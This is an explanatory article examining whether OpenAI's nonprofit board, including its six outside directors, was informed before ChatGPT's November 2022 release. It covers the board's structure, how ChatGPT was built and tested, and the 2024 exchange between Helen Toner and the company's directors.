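# Whether OpenAI's board was told before ChatGPT was released, and what a nonprofit board should be told

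## OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2022

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors had the final say over who ran it. A year later they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board about key decisions in advance, including the launch of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024). Judging that claim requires knowing who sat on the board and how its members usually got their information.

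### How a nonprofit came to control a company with investors

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities and similar bodies. Their stated purpose, according to OpenAI's (2025) letter to California's attorney general, was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability) for humanity as a whole and not for private profit. Donors funded the early years. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions of $13.8 million in 2016 and $49.9 million in 2018, by which time OpenAI was spending slightly more than it took in.

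That was far short of what the founders had come to think they needed. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and hiring, and that no existing legal form would let it raise such sums while keeping its mission first. So it created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put up money and have little say. Investors and employees became limited partners with capped returns. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their stake, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI reported to California in a 2020 filing that the nonprofit had also contributed tangible and intangible assets to the partnership.

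OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 sets out the chain of control. The nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., controlled a company called OpenAI GP LLC. That company controlled the partnership, which controlled another company, OpenAI LLC. The nonprofit's directors therefore governed all three entities, although the nonprofit itself had become very small, with 2022 revenue of $44,485 and two reported employees.

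Investors got no corresponding control. Fortune (2023) noted that this was odd for a venture that needed so much capital, since people who supply money on that scale usually get governance rights or board seats in return. One director, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation among the investors, but no investor was entitled to a seat. As a result, nobody was on the board to push for a quick profit, but nobody there had an ordinary investor's motive to press the chief executive for news either.

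The directors had to protect the nonprofit's mission, which its 2022 tax return describes as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The partnership's first obligation was to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's published statement of principles, and investors and employees agreed in writing that this obligation came before their own returns. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), three scholars of nonprofit law, argue that the structure was designed to put the charitable purpose first and that it needed continuing board oversight to work.

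The 2019 announcement set voting rules for conflicts of interest but had no rule about releasing products. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. OpenAI wrote at the time that it was concentrating "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", so it had little reason to write a rule about releases.

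The board's greatest power was over the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers without managing the organisation itself, and that one of its most important tasks is to choose the chief executive, evaluate their work and, if necessary, dismiss them. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, but OpenAI's directors had already acted on the same understanding in November 2023, when they fired Altman.

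The board could also add or remove directors by majority vote and was responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the time of the dismissal. A committee of disinterested directors set the chief executive's pay. The board also voted on large contracts. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a report of another day of the trial, covers the testimony of Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023. She voted for the 2023 agreement under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. She also described a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had a financial interest. The two men disclosed the interest and did not vote.

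OpenAI has since replaced this structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation now appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group.

### The nine directors

The 2022 tax return is the best dated source for who was on the board at the launch. It lists nine directors and reports nine voting members at the end of the year, so none of them had left by then. All nine also appear in the 2021 filing, where Ilya Sutskever's title is research director, so none of them joined only in December 2022, after the launch. The hours in the table are the weekly averages reported in the 2022 return.

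| Director | Position | Outside director? | Hours for the nonprofit | Hours for related companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | 5 | 35 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and executive of OpenAI | No | 5 | 35 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | No | 5 | 35 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | 3 | 0 |
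| Reid Hoffman | Technology investor | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Will Hurd | Former member of the US House of Representatives | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Shivon Zilis | Technology investor who also worked for Musk's companies | Yes | 3 | 0 |

From here on, "outside director" means a director who was neither an executive nor an employee of OpenAI. The return lists six voting members as independent, which matches the table. It also shows that Zilis and Hurd each received $75,000 from related companies that year, while the other four outside directors received nothing.

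OpenAI's web pages are less reliable on board membership. The 2019 announcement includes Zilis in a list of board members dated 11 March 2019, but the tax return for that year lists Sue Yoon and not Zilis. Zilis testified that she joined the board in 2020. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) gives the same year and adds that she had been advising OpenAI since 2016.

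Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis were directors when ChatGPT came out, and any of them might have heard about it beforehand. They left during 2023 and played no part in Altman's dismissal, so the board of six that accounts of the dismissal usually describe leaves out three people who matter to this question.

The nine directors included Altman, who ran the company that released ChatGPT, and Brockman and Sutskever, who worked there full time. "The board was not informed" can therefore only sensibly mean that nobody told the six outside directors.

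The claim could still mean either of two things. One is that OpenAI did not notify the outside directors as a group, whether at a meeting or in a message to all of them. Toner can speak to this from her own knowledge, since she would have been among those notified. The other is that none of the six had heard about the release beforehand by any route. This claim is much stronger, and no single director could vouch for it without knowing everything Altman might have told Hoffman or D'Angelo in private. If one director turned out to have known, the second claim would be false, but the first could still be true.

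If nobody told the other directors, Altman had the clearest responsibility as chief executive, and Toner's complaint is about him. But Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board, and either of them could have passed on whatever he knew.

### How news reached the outside directors

Outside directors generally learn about an organisation at board meetings, from the chief executive's updates between meetings, and from informal conversation with executives, staff and one another. At OpenAI nearly all of this depended on people who worked for the company. The nonprofit had no sizeable staff to gather information for the directors. Its secretary and treasurer, Chris Clark, worked 10 hours a week for the nonprofit, which paid him $50,000, and 30 hours for related companies, which paid him $325,000. According to Piedmont Exedra's summary of her testimony, McCauley, who joined the board in November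 2018, also said that the structure needed OpenAI's leadership to keep the board informed.

How often the board met in 2022 is unclear. On the federal tax form, charities must report whether they document their board meetings, but not how many they held. The trial reports of Zilis's, McCauley's and Toner's evidence don't give a figure either, though minutes or full deposition transcripts may well contain one. It is therefore also unclear whether a scheduled meeting fell in the weeks before the launch. This matters because leaving the launch off the agenda of a mid-November meeting would be different from failing to send the board a special message between meetings.

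Sutskever said in a deposition that Toner and McCauley did not attend every meeting in person and that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, according to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a blog summary. They could have joined by video, but they would probably have had fewer of the chance conversations that directors have in the building. The board was doing business in 2022. In July, Zilis told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her children, and the board then considered whether she could stay on and decided she could.

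Informal contact seems to have been uneven. Sutskever said he had not dealt with Toner and McCauley often before the crisis of November 2023. Asked how well they knew OpenAI's operations, he answered that they seemed to have "some familiarity" but that he found it hard to assess. Zilis, by contrast, had known the founders for years and considered Altman a friend. Two outside directors with the same vote could therefore have had quite different chances of hearing about a product over coffee. (This is an inference about opportunity. It is no evidence that Zilis did hear.)

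The hours in the tax return also support this. The six outside directors are listed at three hours a week each, or 18 in total, while the three insiders together gave the related companies 105. These look like estimates rather than timesheets, since every outside director has the same round figure for the nonprofit. But OpenAI itself estimated that its board was part-time, and people with three hours a week will mostly learn what somebody chooses to send them.

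Employees also had no formal way to inform the board without going through the executives. According to OpenAI's tax return, the nonprofit had no written whistleblower policy in 2022 and would adopt one "as part of an overall governance update". An employee who thought the directors should know about a coming release could still have written to one of them.

Toner testified in 2026 that she had become used to the board not being informed about things. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* connects the remark with ChatGPT, while Piedmont Exedra connects it with the later release of GPT-4. In either case, she was describing a pattern, which would make it less surprising, though not necessarily less serious, if the board wasn't told about a particular launch.

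### Advance notice, approval and reporting afterwards

People arguing about ChatGPT's launch tend to run together three different things that a board can get from management.

Approval means that a decision cannot take effect until the board or one of its committees consents. The 2023 Microsoft agreement passed by a vote of this kind.

Advance notice means telling the board of a decision before it takes effect, without asking for its consent. A director who gets notice can ask what testing the product has had, object, or ask for a meeting. In the extreme case, she can try to assemble a majority against the chief executive. She has time to do all of this with a month's notice, but may only have time to send an email if she is told the evening before.

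Reporting to the board after the event cannot change a decision, but it helps directors judge the person who made it. OpenAI's 2022 tax return is an example. It lists ChatGPT among the year's research milestones, and OpenAI says the board reviews and approves the whole return before it is filed. The directors therefore received a formal document that mentioned ChatGPT, but long after the launch.

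Toner's complaint is about advance notice, so saying that the launch did not need the board's approval does not address it. A chief executive may be free to act alone and still be expected to tell the board first. What the law expected is a separate question. Neither the 2019 rules nor the 2022 return contains any requirement for a vote on product releases, so the statement that the board "did not know" does not by itself show that Altman bypassed a required vote.

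Approval and notice also leave different evidence. Approval should appear in the minutes as a resolution or a vote, so if the minutes contain neither, the board probably did not approve the release. Notice may be no more than a line in an email or a remark at the end of a call, so its absence from the minutes is much weaker evidence that the board was not told. Notice can also be partial. An outside director might have known that OpenAI was building a conversational model without knowing that it would be released to the public on 30 November, and two honest people could later disagree about whether that director had been told about ChatGPT.

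## How ChatGPT was built and released

OpenAI settled on ChatGPT's release date only about two weeks in advance, so nobody could have told the outside directors the date much before the middle of November 2022. Work on the project had begun earlier, and several people involved have described its history in interviews. Their accounts mostly agree, but the interviewees all still worked for OpenAI and ChatGPT was already famous, so they had some reason to remember it as a modest experiment that surprised its makers. OpenAI's launch post and press reports from the same days provide a partial check on these accounts.

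### The decision to release it

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 research project in which a language model searched the internet and wrote answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the researchers liked WebGPT's conversational format and built a similar one for GPT-3.5, a newer family of models. For a while they called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5". OpenAI also demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference in 2022, but hardly anyone noticed.

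For part of that autumn OpenAI did not plan to release the chatbot. A February 2023 Forbes article, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), reported that Altman and his colleagues had shelved it in favour of tools for particular fields. They reversed course in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and the image generator Stable Diffusion and similar products set off a boom in AI. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a similar account in an interview with the investment firm a16z. She said that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, and that people there were so excited about it that they had put ChatGPT "in the rearview mirror".

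If somebody had briefed the board while the chatbot was shelved, they could accurately have said that OpenAI had a conversational model and did not intend to launch it. Toner says she was not told about the later decision to launch. OpenAI may have made that decision only two weeks before the release, but that was enough time to email the board.

The team argued about whether to release ChatGPT yet. Some wanted to wait and build it on GPT-4, or at least polish it first, especially since Meta had just withdrawn its own language model, Galactica, after it produced false research. Others worried that competitors would launch first, according to a New York Times report cited by The Verge. Altman and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both pushed for an early release because they thought it was important to get AI to people quickly. Two members of the team, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, said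 that Schulman had the deciding vote. With two weeks left in November, he decided to launch on November 30, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans.

It is less clear who first proposed bringing the chatbot back. Forbes attributes the reversal only to OpenAI as a whole, and Murati said only that "we" started thinking about it.

Schulman was not a director, but Altman was, and he took part in the argument. So if nobody told the outside directors, it was not because the chief executive was also unaware. Brockman knew about the project too, since the post that introduced ChatGPT lists him among more than 80 contributors (OpenAI, 2022). Altman and Sutskever are not on the list, but it seems to credit the people who built ChatGPT, so Sutskever's absence is weak evidence about what he knew. As chief scientist, he very probably knew about the model, though perhaps not the release date.

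Murati also explained the timing, saying that OpenAI had decided to spend six months making GPT-4 safer and better at doing what users intended, and that getting researchers' feedback on ChatGPT was one way to help. The launch post partly supports her, since it gives users' feedback as the reason for the release. But if OpenAI had wanted only researchers' opinions, it could have invited a few hundred of them, as it was already showing GPT-4 privately to selected customers. Instead it opened ChatGPT to anyone who visited the website. Fear of competitors would better explain both the hurry and the wide release, although the evidence for that motive is second-hand. Both motives could have been real, and different people on the team may have held them.

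### Which parts of ChatGPT were eight months old

In a 2024 reply to Toner, two current directors said OpenAI had built ChatGPT on an existing model that had been available for more than eight months. The dates support this for the underlying model.

OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 models on text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021, as AIwire (2022) reported, and finished training the one behind ChatGPT in early 2022. Developers could use GPT-3.5 from March 2022, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, through OpenAI's API, a paid programming interface that lets them build the models into their own software. GPT-3.5 had therefore been available for about eight to nine months when ChatGPT was released on 30 November. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team (the group working on making AI do what its users want), said the same basic models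 had been available for "almost a year". That somewhat overstates the time, unless he was counting from the release of InstructGPT in January 2022.

InstructGPT was an earlier step toward ChatGPT. After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it gets, so it may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI gave GPT-3, its 2020 model, further training (called fine-tuning) to make it follow instructions instead, and named the result InstructGPT. It then did the same with its newer generation of models. Its developer documentation listed code-davinci-002, a base model suited to completing code, and text-davinci-002, a version of that model that followed instructions.

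None of those names includes "GPT-3.5". A week after the launch, AIwire described GPT-3.5 as an update that OpenAI had not previously announced, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* presented ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 as arriving together. A director who followed the company's announcements would probably not have seen the name before 30 November, even though paying customers had been using the models since the spring.

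ChatGPT needed another round of training on top of this. The launch post describes the process, which went roughly as follows:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form, and trained the model to imitate the result.
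2. The trainers talked to the chatbot. OpenAI picked some of its messages at random, generated several alternative replies to each, and had the trainers rank them by quality.
3. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores a reply according to how highly people would be likely to rank it.
4. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies would score higher. OpenAI went through this process several times.

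The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT and wrote that only the data collection was slightly different this time. Schulman told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the models' raw abilities did not differ much on standard benchmarks. But ChatGPT was better at working out what people wanted, and they could refine their requests through conversation. According to Leike, the raters also looked for behaviour that suited an assistant, such as asking for clarification when a request was unclear and refusing tasks it was not supposed to do.

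The table separates the parts of the release.

| Part | Before 30 November 2022 | From 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | GPT-3.5, through the API since March | A model from the same family |
| Conversational fine-tuning | Invited testers only | Open to the public |
| Access | Paid API that required programming | Free website that required only typing |
| Audience | Developers and the users of their products | Anyone with an internet connection |

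Only the underlying model, in the first row, was eight months old. The directors' statement is accurate about that model but omits everything in the other three rows, which made ChatGPT different from what OpenAI already sold. Heaven notes that OpenAI had not pitched any of the earlier versions to the public. Murati called the technology in the API and in ChatGPT "fundamentally the same", but also said that the public's reaction had been totally different.

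Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, gave a stronger version of the company's argument when he remarked that the base model was already public and that ChatGPT was a much more aligned and "safe" version of it. If so, a typical conversation with ChatGPT carried less risk than a typical exchange with the old model. But the total risk also depends on the number of conversations. If, for illustration, the new training halved the rate of harmful answers while the free website brought in a hundred times as many conversations, there would be fifty times as many harmful answers. OpenAI did not expect that kind of growth, which is a good reason to look at its forecasts, but an improvement in the model does not by itself make the release less significant.

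At about this time, OpenAI also released text-davinci-003 to developers, another new GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback. Toner complained about ChatGPT but did not mention that model, which suggests that she was concerned about a public product rather than another round of fine-tuning.

### The safety checks

OpenAI tested ChatGPT before releasing it. About 50 friends and relatives of the team tried the prototype, and Nick Turley, who became ChatGPT's head of product, emailed each of them every day. Schulman said that people had been testing earlier versions for a few months. Leike described some extra red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He said "everybody at OpenAI" tried to break ChatGPT, and so did outside groups.

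Kim told The Verge that the team had built most of the system by the time Schulman made his decision but had not yet tested it for security vulnerabilities, so the team spent much of the last two weeks on red-teaming.

The team decided whether to release ChatGPT by comparing it with models that were already available. Schulman said that if it was better than InstructGPT and the others on factual accuracy and other safety issues, it "should be good to go". It seemed somewhat more accurate and safer in what he called "our limited evaluations". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs they found, so the risk felt acceptable for a research preview. In Heaven's account, the team treated ChatGPT no differently from earlier models because it considered the existing standard sufficient.

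That was a reasonable test of the model, and OpenAI was open about what it had not fixed. The launch post warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense or responded to harmful instructions. It also said that OpenAI's filter for unsafe content, the Moderation API, would miss some unsafe content and wrongly block some safe content. The test was much less suited to showing what would happen when the audience changed. Developers who paid for the API had at least some idea of what a language model was, whereas a schoolchild with a free account might not. Agarwal acknowledged a few months later that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems "bubble up and become critical". Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would care about its politics.

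The staff do not seem to have been well informed either. The Atlantic reported in November 2023, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), that many employees who were not directly involved did not realise the launch had happened, including some "in safety functions". This seems to conflict with Leike's "everybody at OpenAI", unless he was speaking loosely or people tested the model without learning when it would be released. The report does not mean that all of the company's safety staff were uninformed, since Leike led the alignment team and the launch post credits both him and Agarwal.

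If even some safety staff did not know about the launch, it seems less likely that OpenAI chose to keep it from the board in particular, and more likely that the company was telling everyone little. That helps Altman on motive but helps him less on oversight, because those staff could not have told the directors about the launch.

None of the people Heaven and The Verge interviewed mentioned a formal sign-off or the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed certain models before release. They may just have left these out, since nobody seems to have asked them about governance. By their accounts, the review consisted of several months of informal testing, two weeks of concentrated red-teaming, and a comparison with models already available.

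### What the staff expected, and what happened

OpenAI's staff did not think they were launching an important product. According to The Atlantic, some of those who knew about the release bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge describes a poll on Slack, the company's messaging system, where most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Somebody suggested a million, and colleagues called that wildly optimistic. The two accounts differ on the highest guess, either because there were two polls or because nobody was willing to bet on a million.

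Other accounts also suggest that OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so successful. Brockman told Forbes that none of them had been "that enamored" of the chatbot. Murati remembered worrying in the week before the launch that it was not good enough. As far as Fedus could recall, only about a tenth of the 50 friends and relatives used it every day, although two of them, both company founders, had it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. Turley said he would certainly not have launched just before a holiday week if he had known what was coming.

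Some people at OpenAI were less pessimistic. Fedus told Heaven that the private test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy the product, and Schulman expected it to gain a following. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote on Twitter that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal", though he also called ChatGPT an early demo and "very much a research release". His tweets do not include an estimate of user numbers. His expectations matter because he was responsible for telling the board, and the betting pool is evidence only of what the employees who took part expected.

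OpenAI's launch post called ChatGPT a "research preview" and a "research release", so the company did not invent the research description later to answer its critics. The Verge attributes a longer phrase, "low-key research preview", to the team, which wanted to keep expectations down. The post does not use the word "low-key", and no published account quoted by The Verge or Willison identifies who coined the full phrase. It became a joke inside OpenAI almost at once, and employees had it printed on laptop stickers.

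The label "research preview" described OpenAI's purpose and the unfinished state of the product but did not limit who could use it. According to the post, ChatGPT would be free "during the research preview", which implied that OpenAI might charge for it later. The company introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023.

Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. Fedus said the team realized the next day that this was big. Brockman announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days, already ten times the highest bet for the full week.

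The later figures are less certain. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gave 100 million users in January, two months after the launch, citing "some estimates". The Verge, which had interviewed the team, reported more than 30 million after two months. They may have counted different things, and "more than 30 million" does not strictly contradict 100 million. Even 30 million is 300 times the highest guess in the betting pool, though that guess was only for the first week.

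The forecasts help the company's case more than the eight-month argument does. An executive who sincerely expects 50,000 people to try an experimental website could easily not think to tell the board. But the forecasts excuse less than people sometimes claim, because they cover only the number of users. A director might have wanted to know about the release for other reasons, such as the worry about competitors or the late security testing.

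### What the outside directors had already seen

According to Nathan Labenz, at least one outside director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, before ChatGPT came out. Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer, joined the red team for GPT-4. He writes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he received access to an early version in August 2022 and tested it for the next two months. He came away worried that OpenAI did not have the model under control. When the company would not tell him about its safety plans, he took his concerns to a member of the board.

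Labenz was shocked by how little the director knew. The director had seen a demo and heard that GPT-4 was strong, but had never used it, and was confident of getting access on request. By then, outside customers had been using the model for more than two months. Labenz does not name the director, but he once writes "her". The three insiders on the board were all men, so she must have been an outside director, either McCauley, Toner or Zilis.

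Labenz thinks an OpenAI director who did not bother to try GPT-4 was herself at fault, but that Altman may also have failed to make clear that the model needed the board's attention. His account is one participant's recollection of events a year earlier, and OpenAI had removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders. But he supported the release of GPT-4, and he took the launch of ChatGPT with a weaker model as a sign that OpenAI was testing its safety methods sensibly, which fits Murati's explanation.

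The director did look into Labenz's complaint. OpenAI's staff told her that he was not to be trusted, and she wrote back to him that she would take the matter up internally. In the autumn of 2022, then, an outside director was in touch with the company about the safety of its newest model. ChatGPT came out "weeks later". OpenAI may not yet have decided to launch it when they spoke, so the staff may have had no date to give her, but they could have mentioned that a conversational version of GPT-3.5 existed. Labenz does not report whether they did.

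She would not have learned much about ChatGPT from seeing GPT-4, and it might have misled her. A director who knew that OpenAI was still testing its best model, with no launch date in sight, could reasonably have assumed that the next big public release was some way off.

There is less evidence about the chat prototype. Neither The Verge nor Heaven names any outside director among the early testers. Hoffman, D'Angelo or Zilis could have tried it through friends at the company, or seen the chatbot that OpenAI demonstrated at Build, without anyone recording it. They might not have known it as ChatGPT, since the team chose that name in what Turley remembered as a split-second decision. Toner, however, testified in 2026 that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the trial.

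## The 2024 claim and the company's reply

Toner first said this publicly on 28 May 2024, eighteen months after the launch and six months after she and three other directors dismissed Altman. The board had not mentioned ChatGPT when it announced the dismissal, nor had OpenAI when it published the results of the inquiry that followed. By then, the two sides had been arguing for months about whether Altman was honest with his board, but the public had very few examples to check.

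### The dismissal and the WilmerHale review

The board announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman would leave. According to OpenAI (2023), the directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples, so readers could not tell whether they meant that he had said something false or that he had kept quiet. Fortune (2024) later recalled that, without clear reasons, Altman seemed to be the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs".

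He returned within days, under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair. Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed on from the old board. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee an independent review of the dismissal, and OpenAI announced on 8 December that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Toner gave little detail over the next few months, at least partly because somebody had advised her to keep quiet during the investigation, according to the host's introduction to The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024).

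WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including some with former board members. It evaluated management and governance issues that people had brought to that board, and others it identified itself. That scope was broad enough to include the launch of ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not list the issues in its summary, and it did not publish the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

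None of the published findings is about the launch. The main one is that a loss of trust between the former board and Altman led to his dismissal. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's November statement accurately described its decision and reasons, so the firm accepted that the directors fired Altman because they thought he was not candid with them. The summary leaves open whether they were right.

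WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its AI development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. That list does not include statements to the board, so it is compatible with a complaint that Altman failed to tell the directors about a product.

The finding that got the most attention was that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) overstates this finding in its headline, though its first sentence refers only to wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. A board may have the right to fire a chief executive without having a duty to do so, so WilmerHale could have written the same sentence even after establishing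 that nobody told the directors about ChatGPT.

Taylor was fairly generous to his predecessors at this point. OODA Loop quotes him telling reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith" and that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust". Toner and McCauley answered with a joint statement, which Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reproduced. They repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". This accusation was more serious than a lack of candour, but they still gave no examples.

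### What Toner said on the podcast

The examples came in May. On 26 May The Economist published an article in which Toner and McCauley defended Altman's dismissal and argued that AI companies cannot govern themselves. Two days later TED released its interview with Toner. In a post reproduced in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she wrote that she had recorded it a few weeks earlier and that it was her first long interview since the inquiry had closed.

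TED supplied a transcript of the relevant part, which appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner began with a general charge. For years, she said, Altman had made it hard for the board to do its job, by withholding information, by misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes by "outright lying to the board". She could not share all her examples, but she offered a few to show the kind of thing she meant, and ChatGPT came first. When it came out in November 2022, she said, "the board was not informed in advance". She then added: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." (A machine-made transcript of the episode has two more words, "about that", after "advance". The meaning is the same.)

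Of the three things Toner accused Altman of, only withholding information fits what she said about ChatGPT. She did not say that he had lied about it or deliberately hidden it, or that the launch had needed the board's consent. She also said "the board" and "we" without naming anyone, so she may have been speaking for all the outside directors or only for those she had discussed it with.

Her other examples were of a different kind, and some had stronger public evidence than others. The table draws on Transformer's transcript and on *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which goes through her claims one at a time.

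| Subject | What Toner said | What else was public in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Nobody informed the board in advance | The company explained why the launch had seemed minor |
| OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund | Altman did not tell the board that he owned it | OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it and had held it only temporarily |
| Safety processes | Altman gave the board inaccurate information about them several times | No details |
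| Toner's research paper of October 2023 | Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board | Press reports based on anonymous sources, and a general denial from Altman |

Toner said Altman could always find an "innocuous sounding explanation" of why each case was not a big deal or why others had misinterpreted it. But after years of such cases, she said, all four directors who fired him felt unable to believe what he told them.

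By her account, the launch of ChatGPT was one of the things that made the directors doubt Altman, but it did not cause his dismissal almost a year later. In the meantime, she said, the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes. In October 2023, two executives told them that they could not trust Altman either, and sent screenshots and other documents to support this. The directors discussed the matter for several weeks before dismissing him.

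The headlines gave the launch a bigger part in Altman's firing. Fortune put "why Sam Altman was fired" and "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" in the same headline. Xataka On's *We Learned About ChatGPT on Twitter* presented the launch as another possible reason for the feud and added that Altman had reportedly approved it without notifying the board. Toner had not said who approved it, and the team says John Schulman made the final decision. The Bloomberg report that the South China Morning Post ran as *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* was more careful, noting that the launch had been relatively quiet and that ChatGPT became a hit only over the following days and weeks.

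Toner's remark about ChatGPT spread because far more people had heard of ChatGPT than of the OpenAI Startup Fund. As a result, the best-known example in her case was also one of the easiest to excuse.

### Three replies from the company's side

TED sent Altman the transcript and invited him to respond. A couple of hours later it received a statement from Taylor instead, which the host read out at the end of the episode. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner continued to revisit these issues. He listed the motives WilmerHale had ruled out, pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return, and said the company was focused on its mission. He did not mention ChatGPT or any of Toner's other examples. He also left out the finding about the loss of trust, which he had emphasised to reporters in March.

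That statement was written within a couple of hours, so it would be unfair to make much of what it left out. Taylor and Summers gave a more considered answer in The Economist on 30 May. Most of their article was about the dismissal and the regulation of AI, but Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) quotes its two sentences about the launch. They wrote that, although it was "perhaps difficult to remember now", OpenAI had released ChatGPT "as a research project" to learn how useful its models were in conversation. They added that OpenAI had built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, an existing model that had been available for more than eight months.

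Both sentences describe the product, in a way that makes telling the board sound unnecessary. Taylor and Summers did not write that anyone had told the directors or that Toner was mistaken. Their argument assumes, without saying so, that a nonprofit board does not need to hear in advance about a research project built on an existing model. A reader who rejects that assumption can accept both sentences and still agree with Toner.

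The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* also attributes to them the argument that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's commercial success. The two sentences that Business Insider quotes do not make that argument, though "difficult to remember now" may hint at it.

The third reply came from Altman, who appeared by video at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the same day as the Economist article. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him about Toner's comments. "I disagree with her recollection of events," Altman said, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*. He added that he probably did not want to get into a "line-by-line refutation". He did not say whether he disputed her account of ChatGPT's release.

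Altman was more specific in another interview, which *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes. He said OpenAI had called ChatGPT "a low-key research review" at the time and had not expected what happened. ("Review" is presumably a slip, or a transcription error, for "preview".) People often attach the phrase "low-key research preview" to the company's defence as a whole, but neither Taylor's statement to the podcast nor the two sentences from The Economist contain it. Altman did use nearly the same words, though, so commentators did not simply add the phrase later.

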